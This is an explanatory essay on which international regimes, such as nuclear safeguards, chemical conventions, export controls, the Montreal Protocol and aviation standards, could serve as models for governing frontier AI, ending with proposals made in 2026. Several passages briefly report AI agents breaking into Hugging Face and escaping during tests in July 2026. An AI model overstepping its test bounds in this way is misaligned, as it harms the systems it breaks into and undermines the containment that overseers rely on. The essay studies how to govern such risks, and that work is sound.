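| Existing regime | Instrument | Chips | Weights | Algorithms | Deployment | Main escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Accounts and inspections | Yes | No | No | No | Forbidden runs on declared chips; copied weights |
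| Chemical and biological weapons conventions | Ban by purpose | In law only | In law only | In law only | Partly | Hidden purposes; accidents |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Export licences | Partly | If unpublished | If unpublished | No | Publication; domestic and remote use |
| Montreal Protocol | Caps on production and supply | New ones | No | No | No | Chips already sold; better algorithms |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Common standards, applied by national regulators | No | Partly | No | Yes | Published weights; military use; changes after approval |

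### The case for a nuclear-style agency

IAEA safeguards apply to uranium, thorium and plutonium in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, so the agency has no authority over data centres. Advocates want a new agency that would do for chips what the IAEA does for nuclear material. Politicians also make the comparison. In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN secretary-general, called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026).

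*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a more detailed case, based on how few companies are involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls trade in equipment with both civilian and military uses. Each item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield expects that international rules could focus on five to ten companies.

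Under this plan, an International AI Agency would promote access to AI and check that states regulate their developers. It would start with joint model tests and later try out data centre inspections. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would let states import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their national rules. The Montreal Protocol gave governments a similar reason to join by banning trade with non-parties.

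Belfield's argument depends on frontier training staying expensive. Training compute grew about 10,000-fold from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Another increase of that size by 2030 would bring a run to 2 × 10^29 FLOP and require tens of millions of H100-equivalents. About 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025, so no one could carry out such a run in secret.

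Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved a lot or if developers learned to train models across scattered sites. Better algorithms already seem to reduce the compute needed for a given ability three- to sixfold each year. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, more than two years after GPT-4, with only about three times as much compute. An agency that watched only the largest training runs could therefore miss a dangerous ability that first appeared in a smaller one.

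Inspectors would also have to tell training from other work. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and similar signs with 95 per cent accuracy. If 20 of the world's 1,000 large clusters were training frontier models, and the software were right about 95 per cent of each kind, it would flag 19 of the 20 but also 49 of the other 980. Most of the flagged clusters would not be training frontier models. That might be acceptable if inspectors could visit all 68. But researchers tested the software on operators who were not trying to fool it, and nobody has measured how well it works against those who are.

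### Why critics say AI spreads like knowledge

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of these stress its limits because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI changes faster than institutions do, and private companies lead its development. In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thought such an agency unlikely for a similar reason, that it is hard to control how the technology spreads (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

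Past cases partly support the critics. Michael Vermeer's 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, one of the works Hatz reviews, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Encryption is the closest of these to model weights. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software for years, but programmers published the code and foreign firms wrote their own, and in 2000 the government gave up most of the controls. Vermeer warns against drawing overly strong conclusions from such cases.

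But nuclear knowledge spread too. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Hatz summarises, describes how Soviet spies obtained the project's secrets despite the security at Los Alamos. Safeguards can still work because a person who knows how to build a bomb cannot build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The disagreement over AI is therefore mainly about whether someone with the knowledge still needs a scarce material. They do if they want to train a new frontier model, because a run of 10^26 FLOP takes tens of thousands of chips, but they may need only a dozen or so chips to run a model they have copied or downloaded.

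This explains why careful advocates limit their claims to chips. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, want to govern computing hardware but accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also accept that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear counterpart and could undermine hardware controls. Baker, another author in the review, argues that checking an AI treaty could become no harder than the nuclear weapons checks that states have managed, provided the checks focus on chips and researchers develop the methods in advance.

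Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, does not want to copy his agency's role for AI. In July 2026 he told RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026) that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, and that it was almost impossible for one system to cover what is happening in Russia, China and the United States. He preferred to set common criteria and work with the leading companies to get minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. This approach would apply controls to developers rather than to a material.

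In 1946 American officials proposed a stronger control than accounting, an international body that would own the raw materials for bombs and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. An AI equivalent would train the frontier models and keep the weights, so states would not have to check one another's runs. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, have revived the idea. Belfield suggests a smaller version, in which the United States and its allies would move frontier training to a few secure sites. Ord's evidence of spying counts against relying on such secrecy, since he expects ideas to leak and rival teams to stay close behind. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. A monopoly would therefore also need to stop everyone else from training, which would again require tracking chips.

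### Banning a purpose instead of an object

The chemical and biological weapons conventions seem to avoid the difficulty with physical objects, because they ban toxic chemicals and microbes according to purpose. An AI treaty could ban models, methods and uses intended for certain ends, such as sabotaging power grids. Negotiators would not have to define a frontier chip or choose a compute threshold. The rule would also cover published weights and future techniques, just as the chemical ban covered the Novichok agents before the parties listed them.

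Existing treaties already impose part of a ban on using AI for harmful purposes. A state that uses an AI model to develop a nerve agent breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention whatever tools it uses, and it must also forbid people on its territory to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention works the same way. A new purpose-based treaty would therefore add most for harms that no current convention covers, such as cyberattacks.

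Inspectors can infer a chemical plant's purpose from the types and quantities of chemicals it holds. They could not do the same with a trillion-weight model, because one model can write software, mark homework and find security flaws. Finding flaws helps both the people who fix them and the attackers who exploit them. A test of types and quantities would clear almost every general-purpose model, though it might catch a model trained only on attack code.

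Inspectors can learn as little from the number of copies of a model's weights as from the quantity of a microbe. A second copy costs almost nothing to make, and they cannot infer intent from it.

A purpose-based ban also does not cover accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, and testing a model is a lawful purpose. If the main worry is that developers will lose control of a system, regulation should not depend on their intentions.

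The ban would work best for deployment through a provider, because requests give some evidence of what a user wants. The provider still has to guess, and Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 blocked many harmless requests from programmers. A treaty could make checking easier by adding lists, as the chemical convention does. The lists might name abilities instead of substances, such as finding and exploiting flaws without human help, and require tests for each. According to Hatz's review, Scharre and Lamberth recommend something similar for military AI, limiting only specific, well-defined capabilities that states want to restrict and can verify.

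### Export licences and production caps

The Wassenaar members could add closed model weights to their control list, as the United States briefly did in its own rules, and require secure storage as a condition of the licence. But the list's exclusions for basic research and public-domain software would leave out published weights and most algorithms. Licences also cover only exports, so a developer that trains on chips made in its own country and serves foreign customers over the internet may never need one.

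The Montreal Protocol's accounting would transfer to chips quite easily, because few firms make them and H100-equivalents could serve as the common unit, as ozone-depleting potential does for gases. But a chip keeps computing for years, whereas a tonne of gas does its harm once. The total number of H100-equivalents sold tripled during 2025 to about 20 million, which implies sales of about 13 million that year. If governments had then frozen annual sales at that level, the total would still have reached about 46 million by the end of 2027, less any chips that had worn out. A freeze on chip sales would therefore only slow the growth of computing power, whereas the freeze on CFCs stopped emissions from growing much further. A cap strict enough to stop computing power from growing would heavily restrict the many ordinary uses of the same chips.

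The Protocol's adjustment procedure, which can tighten a limit for every party six months after the official notice, may be more useful to borrow than its cap. An AI treaty with a compute threshold would need a procedure at least this fast. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability three- to sixfold a year, that compute falls by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4 during the six months of notice. The parties would have to base the new threshold on the compute needed when it takes effect, not when they vote.

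### Aviation-style standards

ICAO is a United Nations agency with 193 member states. It works under the 1944 Chicago Convention, which covers civil aircraft but not those in military, customs or police service. Its members adopt common standards on matters such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and accident investigation. National authorities write the standards into law and certify the aircraft and crews. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. States must recognise each other's certificates if the rules behind them meet the minimum standards, and may turn away aircraft if those rules do not. ICAO audits the national authorities instead of inspecting every aircraft.

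In an AI version, national regulators would test models and supervise developers, while an international body would write the standards and audit the regulators. Belfield's proposal already includes this idea, though under a nuclear name, since its agency would certify a state's rules before the state could import chips. The standards could cover how a provider screens users, protects its model weights and responds when a safeguard fails. They would not require anyone to count copies of the weights, and they would apply to the few companies that run frontier models.

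Accident investigation is probably the easiest instrument to transfer to frontier AI. Under ICAO's rules, investigators try to prevent future crashes, not to assign blame, and they share their findings with other states. AI developers learn little from one another's failures if each investigates alone. Ortega, in Hatz's review, recommends that they decide in advance which events they must report. Otherwise a company can decide after an embarrassing incident that it was too minor to report.

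This system suits aircraft better than AI models. An aircraft has to land, so a state can refuse it, but people can reach a model over the internet or download it. Models with published weights would be almost entirely beyond the system's control. A certified aircraft keeps its approved design, and its maker needs further approval for a major change. A developer can fine-tune a model, connect it to new tools or let it run longer, and any of these may give it abilities that nobody tested. The rule would have to require new approval after significant changes, and regulators would have to decide which changes count.

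Certification before release would also have missed the 2026 escapes, which happened during tests. Aviation partly addresses this problem by normally requiring special permission before a prototype can fly. Regulators could require similar permission before a developer gives an untested agent access to tools and networks.

States mostly follow aviation standards, partly because they want their aircraft to be able to land abroad and their passengers to feel safe. In Mitchell's terms this is largely a coordination problem, in which nobody gains much by breaking the common rule. AI developers in a race, by contrast, may gain by skipping a test. In a model of such races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, investment in safety can even raise the risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. An aviation-style rule for AI would therefore need stronger checks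 than ICAO's, such as audits of developers and a penalty for states that certify carelessly. Belfield's restriction on chip imports is one possible penalty.

### Dividing the parts among several bodies

No instrument in the table controls all of AI, and many authors in Hatz's review conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake. Some expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge overall. Others would deliberately combine functions from several precedents. Inspectors could monitor chips, export licences and security standards could protect the weights, and an aviation-style body could set rules for deployment. The best argument for this division is that each body could apply its rules where they work, and a failure in one would not disable the rest.

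This division is weakest at the boundaries between the bodies. If a small developer distilled a strong model and trained the copy with little compute, the chip inspectors would have no reason to look at the run, and the deployment body would learn of it only if somebody offered the model to the public. The separate bodies for fishing and reefs in the north-east Atlantic had a similar problem. Separate AI bodies would at least have to share information about particular developers and models. None of them would control algorithms, either.

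IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an essay by a former chief of staff at the OECD, warns that responsibility can disappear when many bodies share a problem. The essay also objects to waiting for a perfect institutional fit. Governments quickly set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989, and the essay argues that both times they started from what the new body needed to do. It therefore criticizes searching for an old institution to copy, but agrees that the instrument should follow from the problem.

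The task force may be a closer model than most of the usual candidates. Money moves electronically, and the task force regulates the intermediaries instead of trying to follow every payment. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and member states assess one another's enforcement. Ansari compares proposed identity checks on cloud customers with these banking rules. Cloud providers could add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a compute threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. Model providers could apply similar checks to users of the most dangerous functions. Anyone who runs published weights on their own chips would bypass these intermediaries, as people who pay in cash bypass banks.

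### What the 2026 proposals would use

Most of governments' 2026 proposals concern standards and testing, even when their supporters mention the IAEA. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that 22 political leaders endorsed. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. The leaders also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But the statement resembles ICAO's standards, with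 a list of abilities somewhat like the chemical schedules, and does not include material accounting. It is not binding and does not set the capability thresholds.

Days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and usually leaves firm obligations to later agreements, as the Vienna Convention did for ozone, so it is a way to reach an instrument but does not itself contain one. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan named both the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for telecommunications, as examples of what a new institution might do. He specifically suggested testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems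 may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. "Safeguards" here means protective measures in general, not nuclear-style accounting.

Balakrishnan compared the rules he wanted to traffic lights, which everybody understands the same way. The comparison works for common terms and test methods, but less well for limits that a developer could profit from breaking. He himself thought it was too late to ask for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

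At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, organised by the UN and the Barbadian government, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a multilateral AI framework with independent oversight within a year. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists his aims for it, including comparable assessments, common terminology, lessons from serious incidents and help for countries to test AI in local conditions. These are mainly instruments for sharing information and aligning standards. The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Participants also heard that rich countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, so common tests would be of little use in many places without money and training. Guterres leaves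 office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the call.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, uses a different kind of instrument. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July, and the number later reached 38. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) describes its work as exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies and running joint projects. These activities do not restrict chips, weights or models. At the organization's first summit, in Beijing, Iran called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. A chip agreement like Belfield's would withhold them from states that did not regulate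 their developers.

The organisation also includes few of the relevant actors. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories, but argues that the organisation can influence how people use AI without formal authority. China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join shortly before the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. If the organisation remained a body for sharing technology, American membership would bring in more frontier developers but give them no rules to follow.

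The most specific proposal came on 13 October, when about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. This requirement resembles MARPOL's equipment rules for tankers more than anything in the nuclear regime, because an inspector can examine a test environment before the test begins, as a surveyor can examine ballast tanks before a ship sails. It would have applied directly to the escapes of July 2026, but it would not cover a model after release. Inspectors would also need to monitor network connections during the test,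 because a connection is easier to add unnoticed than a ballast tank is to remove.
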